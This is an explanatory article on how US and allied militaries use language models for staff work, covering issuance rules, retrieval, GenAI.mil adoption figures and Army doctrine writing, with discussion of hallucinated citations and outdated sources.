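# Generative AI in military staff work: using language models to write doctrine, draft policy and read the law

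## What do military staffs read and write, and what are models asked to do with it?

Military staff work is the reading, writing and advising that officers and civilian officials do so that a commander or a minister can decide. A staff gathers reports, looks up what law and policy allow, drafts orders and regulations, and submits papers to someone with the authority to sign them. Since about 2023, armed forces have begun to give parts of this work to large language models ("models" from here on), which learn from large amounts of text and answer by predicting likely words. The best documented case is the United States. Its Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, opened the GenAI.mil portal in December 2025 to give its personnel commercial models for unclassified work. The staff work discussed here is clerical and advisory and involves no weapons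 or choice of targets, though a commander may later act on what the staff wrote.

### The staff and its paper

A military headquarters usually divides its staff by function (personnel, intelligence, operations, logistics, plans, communications) and places a legal adviser near the commander. In the US forces, this adviser is a uniformed lawyer called a judge advocate. Much of what a headquarters produces goes out under the name of someone who did not write it. The Department of Defense's *Writing Style and Preferred Usage* (2020) starts from this fact and advises drafters to keep both the signer and the recipient in mind. A staff officer who has a model write the first draft adds another uncredited writer to this process.

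The early requests made of models were modest. *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (2024) reports that Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up in August 2023 to find low-risk uses, highlighted automatic summaries of doctrine, instructions and policy manuals. Air Force teams built prototypes that drafted flight-test plans and condensed incoming mission reports for commanders. *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (Stenson, 2026) reports that by early 2026 the Army's doctrine writers were using such tools to search hundreds of texts for historical examples and to help them start drafts.

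### Which documents bind, and who may change them

Summaries of a treaty and a field manual can look alike on a screen, even though the originals impose very different obligations. The table lists the main kinds of document in US practice, ranked roughly by authority. The ranking is only approximate because a memorandum signed by the right official can outweigh a manual.

| Document | Who issues and changes it | Who settles its meaning | Force |
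|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty and statute | The President ratifies treaties with the Senate's consent; Congress passes statutes | Courts; inside the executive branch, the President and the Attorney General | Binding law |
| Issuance (directive, instruction, manual) | The Secretary, or the senior official who owns the subject | The owning office, with the General Counsel on points of law | Binds the department |
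| Rules of engagement | The Secretary approves standing rules; commanders supplement them within limits | The issuing authority, on a lawyer's advice | Bind the forces they name |
| Order | A commander | The commander who gave it | Binds subordinates, if lawful |
| Doctrine | The Joint Staff, or a single service | The organisation responsible for the publication | Guides, and leaves room for judgement |
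| Guidance memo | Whoever signs it | The signer's office | Anything from binding policy to mere information |

Rules of engagement state when and how troops may use force. They stay within the law and often permit less than it does. A lower commander may generally tighten them but not loosen them. Orders go out of date faster than any other document in the table, because a commander can replace part of one within the hour by issuing a fragmentary order.

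Issuances are the layer of documents governed by the most explicit rules. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), Instruction 5025.01, took effect on 20 January 2026 and sets out five types. Directives set policy and assign authority at the highest level, and with a narrow exception only the Secretary or the Deputy Secretary signs them. Instructions set policy within one field, and a Principal Staff Assistant signs them. Principal Staff Assistants are senior officials who report to the Secretary, such as the under secretaries and the General Counsel. Manuals give detailed procedures. Administrative instructions govern the headquarters organisations in and around the Pentagon. Directive-type memorandums serve in place of the other types when time is short, and lapse after two years unless someone extends them. Each military department also publishes its own regulations (Department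 of War, 2021).

A new issuance passes through five stages. An action officer, the staff member in charge of the file, writes a draft and clears it within the owning office. Editors at the Directives Division, which runs the system, check it. The draft then goes to every part of the department that it would direct or burden, and each has 30 workdays to concur, object or say it has no stake. An objection normally has to be based on a conflict with law or existing policy, a needless risk, waste, or an unreasonable burden. The General Counsel's lawyers then take up to another 30 workdays to judge whether the text is legally sufficient. Finally, the responsible official signs it and the Division publishes it. The timetable totals 160 workdays, or 192 with an optional early legal review, not counting the first drafting, for which the instruction sets no limit. A substantive change to less than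 a quarter of an existing text takes 98 workdays, and a cancellation takes 51. Much of that time is spent waiting for people with authority to answer, and a faster first draft does not shorten that wait.

Two features of this system matter to anyone who uses a language model with it. Only the copy on the Directives Division's website is authoritative, not one from a model's training data or one that somebody uploaded months ago. The Secretary can also make policy by signed memorandum, without going through the five stages. These memorandums are on the website too, but the public cannot open them there.

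The instruction assigns every issuance to an "office of primary responsibility", which develops and maintains it, but names no official interpreter. A reader in doubt therefore asks that office, and also asks counsel if the question is about law. The President and the Attorney General outrank counsel on legal questions, because under an executive order of February 2025 only they can give authoritative interpretations of law for the executive branch.

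The U.S. Army's *Doctrine Primer* (2019) defines doctrine as fundamental principles, with supporting tactics, procedures and terms, for the conduct of operations, and adds that it is "authoritative but requires judgment in application". The Army separates doctrine from regulations, which cover administration, and from technical manuals, which cover equipment. For the forces as a whole, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Development and Revision Process* (2025) ranks publications as capstone, keystone and core. The services and the combatant commands vote on disputed points, and the Joint Staff's director for force development signs most of the finished publications. The same system produces "joint doctrine notes", stopgaps that are neither authoritative nor approved doctrine. A search tool that does not record this difference will return notes and keystone publications without distinguishing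 them.

The Department of Defense *Law of War Manual* fits none of the rows. The General Counsel's office published it in 2015 and revised it in 2023. It runs to more than a thousand pages and sets out what the department believes the law of war requires, with footnotes to treaties, cases and state practice. It has no issuance number and does not create law. According to its preface, it gives the department's views, not necessarily those of the US government as a whole. Staffs and judge advocates still rely on it heavily. A model that quotes it correctly is reporting one defence department's reading of the law, which a court or an ally may not share.

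### How a model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its developers train it on enormous amounts of text by having it predict each next token and adjusting its internal numbers until the predictions improve. In use, the model computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far, written P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁), then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After the words "Soldiers must operate in accordance with the law of", most of the probability will fall on "war". Further training, partly on answers that people have rated, makes the model respond to requests rather than just continue text. *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* points out that national security users mostly want abilities well beyond the prediction task that developers trained the model on.

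Nothing in that loop checks whether a sentence is true. The same process produces both correct answers and hallucinations, which are statements or sources that the model invents and presents as real. For example, a model asked about legal reviews might cite paragraph 6.4 of the issuances instruction. The number looks plausible, but the section on legal reviews ends at 6.3. Lt. Col. Scott McMahan, one of the Army's doctrine writers, told Stenson that the model can invent material in this way and can also confuse its sources.

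The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval, which works like an open-book exam. Software first cuts the documents into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. A second, smaller model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a user asks a question, the software turns it into a vector q and scores each passage's vector d by how nearly the two point in the same direction, commonly using the cosine q·d / (‖q‖‖d‖). Many systems add an ordinary keyword search. The software pastes the best few passages into the model's input along with the question, and the model writes an answer from them, often with references. Retrieval doesn't change the model itself. The model receives only those passages, not the rest of the library, and it can still misread them or fall back on its training, which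 causes several of the errors described later.

A custom agent is a model set up for one job with standing instructions, usually a document store, and sometimes tools such as search or form filling. In the fuller sense, an agent also works in a loop, taking a step, reading the result and choosing the next step. An agent for issuance writers might open a draft, compare it with the official style guide, mark every banned word and prepare the comment form. People also use "agent" for a plain chatbot with a saved prompt, so you can tell little from the label about what a system can do.

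### Four tasks inside one request

Suppose a Pentagon office owns an instruction dated March 2017, and in October 2026 an action officer asks a model whether the office has to reissue it. The model will probably reply in one smooth paragraph, but to write it, the model has to find a passage, restate it and interpret it. If the officer simply follows the advice, the model has in effect decided the matter too.

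One task for models is finding the right passage in the right edition. In the issuances instruction, the key sentence is that an issuance near its tenth anniversary "should be reissued if it's still required". The current edition is labeled DoWI 5025.01, which is easy to confuse with the cancelled DoDI 5025.01 of 2016. Outdated editions are a common problem. Stenson describes a test question that an AI tool drew from an outdated Army manual, an error caught only because the person writing the test knew the subject. The current instruction also has two other passages on old issuances that conflict. A table has the Directives Division evaluating issuances more than 10 years old, while a later paragraph sets the threshold at 20. A search that returns only one of these passages will produce an answer that sounds confident but is incomplete.

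A model that restates a rule faithfully keeps its verb and its condition. "Offices must reissue instructions every ten years" loses both and is too strong, while "offices may wish to consider reissuing" is too weak. The Department of War's *DoW Issuance Style Guide* (2025) defines these verbs for issuances. "Must" marks a mandatory action, "will" a required future action, and "may" and "can" an option. "Should" means that the action is required unless there is a justifiable reason for not taking it, which is much stronger than its everyday sense. Writers of issuances may not use "shall" at all, though it is common in statutes and treaties. An older set of standards, the Department of Defense's *General changes to all standards*, had already replaced it. The correct paraphrase therefore depends on a definition in a separate document, which someone has to know to consult. That definition doesn't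 cover an Army field manual, where "should" falls under the Army's own formula about judgement.

Staffs have to interpret unclear wording. "Still required" could mean that a statute requires the instruction, or only that people find it useful. The annual review that the Department of War prescribes gives some help, since it tests whether the policy fits current law and whether the duties it assigns are still needed. It is harder to say what counts as a justifiable reason for delay, because the style guide lists none, though a bill before Congress might qualify. The usual rule that a later text prevails over an earlier one can't settle the conflict between 10 years and 20, because both texts took effect on the same day. An editing slip seems the most likely explanation, and the Directives Division could probably clear it up in an email. A model can lay out the possible readings, sometimes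 very well, but its preference among them binds nobody, and this limit matters much more when legal terms are disputed.

**Deciding.** Even with a finished draft, 160 workdays from October 2026 end well after March 2027, so the timetable alone gives the responsible Principal Staff Assistant a real choice. The official can start now and run late, make a smaller change, cancel the instruction, or leave it alone and be ready to explain why. A model could draft a persuasive memo for any of these four options, but the choice depends on staff time, what Congress is likely to do and which disputes with the services are worth having, and little of that information is in any document store. The verb also affects the choice. With "must", the official would only have had to settle whether the instruction was still required, and with "may" the whole question would have been open. Under the issuances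 instruction, the official can delegate approval of administrative changes, such as new job titles, but has to approve a reissue personally unless someone is formally acting in the post.

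## Which militaries have given their staffs language models, and how much are they used?

In a September 2026 talk, James Mazol, the Pentagon's deputy under secretary for research and engineering, estimated that 1.7 million of the Department of Defense's roughly three million personnel had used GenAI.mil, and that about half a million used generative AI almost every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*). He said about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration took office in January 2025.

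### From separate pilots to one portal

Task Force Lima looked for suitable uses, but the services built or bought the first chatbots for their own staffs. The Air Force Research Laboratory developed NIPRGPT, named after the military's unclassified network, and opened it to users in June 2024. The Army had CamoGPT, which it has also used to review training material, and bought access to Ask Sage, a commercial service that offers several companies' models. DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* describes all three as purpose-built tools authorised for military data, some of it classified.

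Each service also had its own rules, and problems with data ownership and procurement slowed everyone down. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later said that staff hadn't known where to find a tool or what they could use it for (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). In the summer of 2025 the department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and it based its plan for a single portal on their commercial models.

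GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025. According to Joint Base San Antonio's official account of the launch, staff learned from posters around the Pentagon and an email from Secretary Pete Hegseth that the unfamiliar program was genuine and that he wanted everybody to use it. At launch it offered only Gemini for Government, a version of Google's Gemini that the department had approved for controlled unclassified information. This approval was the main practical change for staff officers, most of whose drafts are unclassified but not public.

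According to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, the Pentagon's launch announcement praised Gemini's use of retrieval, which checks answers against stored Google search results to reduce hallucinations. That's a weak safeguard for policy work, because Google may have indexed an old edition of an instruction or someone's commentary on it, and it can't index signed memorandums that the public can't open. The department closed part of this gap in June 2026, when its Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) announced that it was moving GAMECHANGER, a search tool with more than 50,000 defence policy documents, to the portal. The CDAO (2026) says the tool often cuts research from months to hours but gives no measurement.

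### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

A month after the launch, Hegseth signed a six-page strategy that made GenAI.mil one of seven priority projects. In it, the Department of War (2026) set out to give three million people the leading American models "at all classification levels", and told the Chief Digital and AI Office to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release. The office was to treat that speed as a primary criterion when buying models. If it meets the target, staffs will often use models that nobody has had long to test on military documents.

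The strategy also gives readers a reason to be cautious about the user figures. Hegseth ordered the office to measure the use of AI systems and their effect on the mission, and said those measures would mainly decide which systems to fund and which to drop. Use is much easier to count than effect, so an office that wants to keep its budget has a reason to report many users, whether or not their drafts are good.

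Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and created a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. On its face, that power could cover many of the department's own issuances. He also gave procurement officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services, so that a vendor's usage policy couldn't restrict how the forces used its model.

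The services adopted GenAI.mil quickly, and by 2 February 2026 five of the six military branches had made it their preferred platform. The exception was the Coast Guard, which is part of the Department of Homeland Security. It was developing its own tool, Ask Hamilton, though its personnel could reportedly access GenAI.mil too. The Air Force began to retire NIPRGPT. The Army made GenAI.mil its main platform but kept some access to its older tools, so the number of GenAI.mil users doesn't include every soldier who uses a language model at work.

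The Navy issued the firmest order. According to Military Times, a January memorandum made GenAI.mil the mandatory generative AI platform for controlled unclassified information across the Navy and Marine Corps, and set a 30 April deadline for commands to move to it. A sailor who opened an account that spring may have done so out of enthusiasm or only because the alternative was no longer available.

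### ChatGPT and Grok arrive, and Claude does not

The Pentagon announced on 9 February 2026 that ChatGPT would join the portal. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reports that in mid-June OpenAI expected to launch it in July, but staff did not get it until 31 August. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, attributes the addition to "months of security testing", and a former defence official told Defense One that such testing involves the Defense Information Systems Agency and the National Security Agency. The department didn't strictly miss the 30-day target, which applies to new models after their public release, but bringing in a new vendor took nearly seven months from the announcement.

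Grok for Government, from Starshield AI, joined GenAI.mil on 31 August, the same day as ChatGPT (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Some earlier reports put Grok on the platform sooner, including MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, which in February described it as already the second model there. The department's launch announcements are better evidence.

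The department intends the new product, ChatGPT Mil, for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. It launched with chat, stored files, shared projects and "custom GPTs", which are saved set-ups for repeated jobs. An official told Defense One that Gemini was useful for searching and ChatGPT for working with text. He may be right, but he gave no test results, and drafters with three models to choose from have to find out by trial which one handles a regulation best.

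Anthropic's Claude, which officials had also promised in December 2025, is absent because of a contract dispute. Anthropic wanted terms barring its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded any lawful use and then designated the company a "supply-chain risk". A federal district judge ruled in August that the designation was illegal, but the legal dispute was still open in late October, when Anthropic was asking the full appeals court in Washington to rehear its challenge, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*.

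Mazol said in September that the department would extend commercial models to its secret and top secret networks and to special access programmes, which restrict information further. GenAI.mil remained a platform for unclassified work. At the same conference, Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, said he worried about computing capacity and wanted models of the right size for each job. This is in tension with the January strategy, since the newest model is often the most expensive to run and a staff officer summarising a memo may not need it.

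Small teams built some of the more specialised tools. A GenAI Task Force under Capt. Ryan Hetrick embeds with units and builds agents for them on GenAI.mil and other platforms. The Army separately built Staff Sgt. Star, a chatbot that uses a curated set of approved documents to answer recruiters' questions about procedure, such as which waiver an applicant needs. Its developers said it saves senior recruiters time, but gave no error rate. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes both projects, based on talks in November 2026.

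On 13 November 2026 the Chief Digital and AI Office became the Super Intelligence Office, after a presidential order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language. The department said that existing programmes would continue, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The new name doesn't mean that the models have crossed any technical threshold. The redesign of the office's website made more difference to outsiders. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the site now names only Stanley and his principal deputy, and that Pentagon spokespeople declined to provide a current organisation chart.

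### What the user figures count

Pentagon officials have given at least eight figures for GenAI.mil's users, worded in at least five different ways. DefenseScoop (2026) quotes the April figure from Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports the weekly figure that Stanley gave on 23 September, the day after Mazol's talk.

| Date in 2026 | Figure | What the official said it counted | Reported by |
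|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February | 1.1 million | "Unique users" to date | DefenseScoop |
| 23 April | More than 1.2 million | "Discrete users" | DefenseScoop |
| 12 June | 1.5 million | People "using AI every day" | DefenseScoop |
| 23 June | Over 1.6 million | Personnel who "have used" it | CDAO |
| 30 June | 1.7 million | Users | Edwards |
| 31 August | More than 1.7 million | Unique users | Military Times |
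| 22 September | 1.7 million, with about 500,000 "power users" | People who "have used" it, and people who seem to use generative AI nearly every day | Harper |
| 23 September | Up to 2 million | People using it in a week | MeriTalk |

A count of "unique users" normally means the number of different people or accounts that have opened a service at least once. Someone who used Gemini once, in December 2025, counts the same as an officer who drafts with it all day. The running total can't fall, even if people stop using the service or leave the department. It also doesn't show what people used the service for, how much time they saved, or whether the output was right.

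Most of the figures are consistent if they are running totals. More than a million people tried the portal in its first eight weeks, another 600,000 or so did by the end of June, and the published total then barely moved until late September. Early curiosity followed by a slowdown is what you'd expect when an employer puts a new tool on every desktop and the secretary tells everyone to try it. By Mazol's numbers, about 57 per cent of the workforce had tried the portal and about 17 per cent used generative AI almost daily. The 17 per cent figure is the better guide to how much models are used in ordinary staff work, although Mazol introduced it with "I would say" and didn't explain how he arrived at it.

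Michael's June claim is much harder to believe. He told an audience at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that 1.5 million people out of 3.5 million were using AI every day. Eleven days later, his department said that just over 1.6 million people had ever used GenAI.mil. If both were right, more than nine in ten of the people who had ever used the portal were using AI daily. He may have meant total users, and DefenseScoop's headline left out the words "every day". However, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the platform has 1.5 million daily users.

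The number of prompts is also evidence against Michael's version. The Chief Digital and AI Office reported "tens of millions" of prompts over the first six months. If that means between 20 and 99 million, the average user sent between about 12 and 62 prompts in half a year. A million and a half people each sending one prompt every working day would produce more than 30 million in one month. There were probably a minority of heavy users and a large number of people who had tried the portal a few times.

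Stanley's weekly figure is higher than Mazol's total, but the number of people who use a service in one week can't exceed the number who have ever used it. Perhaps Mazol was repeating a total from the summer that had since grown, or Stanley was rounding up. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) puts the weekly figure at more than two million, while MeriTalk puts it at "up to" two million. Until the department publishes a definition and a series of weekly counts, the safest figure is about 1.7 million people who had tried the platform by the summer of 2026.

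Accounts also differ on the date of the starting figure of 80,000. Mazol tied it to the beginning of the administration in January 2025, Michael to December 2025, and Stanley to the period before the rollout. Michael also said that staff already used such tools in their private lives, so far more than 80,000 people in the department must have known how to use a chatbot. The portal's clearest achievement was to give those people an approved place to use one at work.

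Counts of agents vary even more. The Chief Digital and AI Office wrote on 23 June of "hundreds of thousands" of agents, and a week later Stanley spoke of more than 100,000 custom ones. People use the word "agent" loosely, so neither number measures how much work the agents do. Training has grown more slowly than use. Michael said in June that 50,000 people had signed up for training, about one for every 30 users, and that there was a waiting list.

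### Claims and complaints

Officials present the portal as a way to cut drudgery. Michael's examples ranged from job descriptions to an annual report to Congress that he said had once taken 200 staff hours and now took five. He didn't say how long anyone spent checking the result. When asked about hallucinations and other mistakes, he said there is "risk in everything", that the department had guardrails and written policies, and that the rules were much the same as for a web browser. A person can misuse either tool, but the comparison works less well for errors, because a browser shows a page somebody wrote, and the reader can consider who wrote it, whereas a model generates a new answer that may match no existing page.

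Early complaints came from users and from officials, most of them anonymous. In February 2026, BGR reported that people liked the tool for memos, slides and award packages, but some doubted that it could do much more. Others disliked having Google results switched on by default, because information from a bad web page could end up in an official answer. One defence official called the platform "a collection of stovepiped commercial products that you lock yourself into". The addition of two more vendors in August partly addresses that complaint, but an agent that a staff builds in one company's product may be hard to move to another's.

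In DefenseScoop's February report, users and experts raised more serious worries about security and preparation. They feared that sensitive data might leak and that an adversary might "poison" developers' training data, and they saw little sign of rigorous training or evaluation before Hegseth told nearly everyone to use the tool. They also asked why the department was paying for something that overlapped with NIPRGPT, CamoGPT and Ask Sage. DefenseScoop found that the department had been "broadly unforthcoming" about real uses and about how it was dealing with the concerns. OpenAI has since partly responded to the worry about leaks, saying that data on GenAI.mil stays inside the government's environment and that the company doesn't use it to train its public or commercial models.

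The most specific criticism came from two people who had tried the platform. Rugge and Schaeffer published *A first look at GenAI.mil* on 12 January 2026, when the portal was about a month old. Both work on Marine Corps education and training, one as a contractor, and they wrote in a personal capacity. They welcomed the portal because staff could finally use generative AI on official material without exposing protected data. They found that it handled PDFs, spreadsheets and images well, turned a document into a slide presentation, and charted performance by rank from an activity report. They still thought it "an unfinished product", a few steps behind what the public could buy.

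Rugge and Schaeffer also complained that the platform didn't keep files, so users had to upload the same documents again for every new query. They saw this mostly as lost time, but in policy work it can also cause errors, because a user may upload last year's edition by mistake. ChatGPT Mil's stored files and projects should reduce the repetition, but stored files also go out of date if nobody replaces them. Rugge and Schaeffer thought the most significant gap was the lack of an application programming interface, which lets other software send work to a model. Without one, staff had to copy text by hand between the chatbot and the systems where they plan and keep records.

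Neither the officials' success stories nor the complaints come from a representative sample of users. The officials were promoting a priority programme, and the critics were describing its first weeks, before it gained several of the features they asked for.

### Other armed forces

Public evidence from other countries is thinner and mostly concerns contracts, research and intelligence work. This does not prove that their staffs lack language models, since Britain, Canada, Australia, Germany, South Korea or India could each put an assistant on its defence network without publishing how many officers use it.

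In January 2026 France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral AI, a French developer, that gives the forces and several related public bodies access to the company's models on French-controlled infrastructure. The announcement does not show how many staff officers use the models for drafting.

NATO finished buying a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. NATO listed language models among the system's features, but said its purposes were targeting, planning, fusing intelligence and speeding up decisions. Planning involves a lot of writing, so some of this use may well be staff work, though NATO didn't describe any drafting in its announcement.

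The evidence for Israel and China is second-hand. The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported in March 2025 that Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, had trained a model on intercepted Arabic conversations. That model is a surveillance tool and has little to do with writing regulations. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers with links to the Chinese military had adapted Llama, Meta's downloadable model, into ChatBIT, a system for military questions and intelligence. Reuters relied on academic papers, which are good evidence that the researchers built a prototype but weak evidence that any Chinese headquarters uses it.

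## How are models used to write doctrine?

The US Army's doctrine writers have described how they use models in more detail than most other military staffs. Their headquarters, the Combined Arms Doctrine Directorate at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, writes the Army's broad, conceptual manuals, while the Army's Centers of Excellence, which are hubs for fields such as intelligence, write the more specialised ones. The Directorate's head, Richard Creed, and Lt. Col. Scott McMahan discussed the work in an Army release in February 2026 (Stenson, 2026). In March, *Your next Army Field Manual might be written with AI* (Nieberg, 2026) gave a fuller account of the daily routine. Both articles rely on the Directorate's own account, and neither measures the time saved or counts the errors.

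### From field reports to a draft

The writers are not necessarily experts in the subject of each manual. They collect reports and data and turn them into guidance. Some of the material comes from specialists who follow the war in Ukraine and brief the Army every week. Staff write up these briefings and load them into databases that the tools can search. McMahan also uses Vantage, the Army's data platform, to look at results from exercises in which soldiers test new equipment and formations.

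The Directorate started with CamoGPT because at first no other tool could handle controlled unclassified information. It then began using commercial models on GenAI.mil, including Gemini.

McMahan told Nieberg that he can give a model 10, 20 or 30 field reports and ask what is similar in them and what is always the case. Suppose 24 out of 30 reports say that units moved their command posts every few hours. The other six may describe units that stayed put and survived, or they may not mention command posts at all. The right doctrine depends on which, so a writer has to read those six reports. If several observers watched the same brigade, a count of reports will also make its habits look more common than they are.

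Writers next match the pattern to existing manuals on tactics, techniques and procedures. McMahan's example was a passage on the operational framework, the Army's way of organising a battlefield by time, space and purpose. He might ask a model which ideas in the airspace control manual would help illustrate his point. This could be one of the more valuable uses, since manuals can easily become inconsistent when different offices write them. The writers then ask subject experts to check their proposed wording.

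Doctrine writers often want a vignette, a short account of a past action, to illustrate a point. The Directorate built a tool inside Vantage that searches hundreds of texts for these accounts. Stenson reports that such a search could once have taken days, especially for a new author. Finding vignettes is one of the safer uses because the writer can read the original text and judge whether the episode fits. Creed said access to the right databases was the basic measure of whether a tool was useful to his staff.

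Writers also use models for first ideas, which McMahan calls "breaking the blank page". In the one case he described, writers who wanted to add substance to an idea gave a tool their initial thoughts. It returned three paragraphs, and they kept one sentence, which he called "really powerful and useful". The other sentences were easy to discard, so keeping only one doesn't make the exercise a failure. But nobody has said which manual the sentence was for, or how long the writers spent reading and rejecting the rest, so the story is weak evidence that the tool saved time, though better evidence that the writers were selective.

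At Fort Huachuca, Arizona, home of the Intelligence Center of Excellence, doctrine writer Adam Wells uses models more freely. He told KGUN 9's *How AI is helping US Army doctrine writers create training manuals faster* that he talks ideas through with a model before writing and has it help with rough drafts. His team can't have an expert for every mission, so it uploads other organisations' doctrine to an agent and uses the agent as a stand-in until it finds a real expert to check the result. Wells also said that one recent product combined what senior leaders wanted clarified with a model's suggestions about what to emphasise. This gives the model some influence over what a document covers, which is harder to review than a sentence because the reviewer sees only the topics that were included.

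Late in the process, writers use models as editors. McMahan might ask for a passage at a 12th-grade reading level (the last year of American high school) and in a tone that suits its readers. This is risky because doctrine gives ordinary words fixed meanings. In Army usage, to seize a bridge is to take it by force, while to secure it is to keep the enemy from damaging it. A model could therefore change the mission by swapping one verb for the other to make a sentence flow.

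A grade level is also only a rough guide to whether soldiers will understand a page. *AI-Driven Support For Military Training Documentation Design* (Przeperski, Pyśk and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking military readers' eyes to find where they pause or go back, then using a model to help revise those passages. This would test clarity on the people who use the manual, but so far it is only a concept.

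### The training plan and the planned tool

McMahan and Maj. Matthew Martinez, the Directorate's information management officer, drew up a four-part plan. Everyone in the Directorate gets basic training in approved tools. Each doctrine division also gets a "master gunner", a highly trained user who helps colleagues with harder problems. The course for new doctrine developers now includes advice on using models. Finally, the Directorate is working with the Combined Arms Command and industry on software made for Army doctrine writers.

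Creed compared the first two parts to the way the Army teaches every soldier some first aid and also assigns a medic to each platoon. The approach is a reasonable way to spread skill, but a writer who doesn't notice an error won't ask the master gunner for help, whereas a platoon can usually tell when someone needs the medic.

Any course on these tools will also go out of date quickly, though lessons on how to check a source should last longer than lessons on a tool's interface. The Combined Arms Doctrine Directorate's *The 12 Days of Doctrine*, a podcast episode from when CamoGPT was the Army's approved model, came with a note that the tool was already changing.

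The Army has published little about the planned software. Stenson gives no vendor, delivery date or test results, but says it should be especially helpful at the Centers of Excellence, which are often short of people and time. According to DefenseScoop's *Army says it's using AI to help produce doctrine*, it was unclear which data the existing tools were drawing on. The article also reports that the military's top authority on bomb disposal technology had warned technicians not to upload closely guarded technical material to AI models, including the Pentagon's own. A tool for all doctrine writers would need rules for that kind of material, since some manuals are much more restricted than others.

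### Two kinds of documented error

In one case, a model based a doctrine-test question on an outdated manual, and Stenson reports that only the user's own expertise exposed the error. Had the question stayed in the test, a candidate who answered correctly from the current manual could have lost the mark. The release doesn't identify the manual or the tool, so we can't tell whether the old text came from a document store or from the model's training.

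McMahan told Nieberg that the most common hallucination he and his colleagues see is an invented source. His example was a 1994 article by a Colonel Jones in *Military Review*, the Army's professional journal. The journal is real and colonels do write for it, but when the staff check, which McMahan said he is paid to do, they find that the article doesn't exist.

A reader can catch an invented article fairly easily because a search for it finds nothing. A search won't expose a citation to an outdated manual, because the manual exists and may well contain the cited sentence. The reader has to know that a later edition changed the answer.

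This is a problem for the Army, whose writers often work outside their own expertise. Wells's team builds stand-in experts for subjects it can't cover, and the planned tool is meant to help most where staff are scarce. So models are most attractive where staff are least likely to notice an outdated rule. Creed has promised that humans will review every line a model produces, and added that this depends on people who "know their business". Wells also wants experts to check that the final text is complete and correct, and thinks AI is "a long ways away" from producing finished doctrine.

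### Other doctrine centres

There is much less evidence from elsewhere. The US Air Force's doctrine centre, the LeMay Center, held an essay contest in spring 2024, and the three finalists discussed how AI could change the service's doctrine in *Air Force Doctrine Podcast* (Self, 2024). In April 2025 the centre published a doctrine note on AI, which *Air Force releases new doctrine note on artificial intelligence* (JBSA News, 2025) describes as guidance on bringing AI into the service's core missions. The note is about AI, but that doesn't show that anyone used a model to write it.

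In December 2024 the Marine Corps issued a general instruction on generative AI, telling users to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use" but also encouraging leaders to let Marines try the technology (Breaking Defense, 2025). The instruction covers Marine doctrine writers, but there is no public account of how they work with models. There is also none for Britain's Joint Doctrine Team, which now maintains the country's joint doctrine publications, according to the government's page on *Defence Futures*.

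NATO has a tool for its custodians, who keep its standards and doctrine up to date. NATO Innovation Hub's *AI CLAIRE* describes working groups that lack the time and capacity to follow everything that might affect a document. The tool searches vetted, unclassified sources, stores what the custodian finds, and sends an alert when something new appears on a chosen topic. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that the tool searches by meaning as well as by keyword, and also covers internal repositories. Neither account mentions drafting. The Innovation Hub's page lists the tool both as "on production" and as a basic version still in testing, so it's hard to say how many custodians rely on it.

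NATO's use of AI is more cautious than Fort Huachuca's because an alert can't put an invented sentence into a manual, though it can miss a development or bury it among less important ones. The alerts also directly address the shortage that NATO's working groups complain of.

### Is doctrine getting faster?

People argue for using models because armies publish doctrine slowly, and soldiers train on old ideas while they wait. Wells said a document traditionally took two to two and a half years. The best evidence that models help is his claim that the new edition of Field Manual 2-0, *Intelligence*, was on its way to publication in 11 months. That would cut the time by 54 to 63 per cent, somewhat more than the "nearly in half" KGUN 9 reported.

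However, Wells also said that the writers had been using AI for only about six months. If those were the last six of the 11 months, the team worked in the old way for the first five. For models to explain all the time saved, the team would have had to do 19 to 25 months of ordinary work in six months, at three to four times its usual speed. That is hard to believe of tools that help with ideas and rough drafts, especially when Stenson describes the changes at Fort Leavenworth as small and McMahan speaks of "shaving at the margins".

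Other changes probably contributed. The Directorate now tracks publications better, using automated forms and ordinary business software. The U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide* attributes faster updates to drone doctrine to giving soldiers new equipment in stages and learning from their experience, and Creed's explanation there is that units are gaining expertise. A revision can also be quicker than a new book if enough of the old text survives. Showing how much models contribute would require comparing the hours spent on research, drafting, comments and approval for similar manuals, and the Army hasn't published such a comparison.

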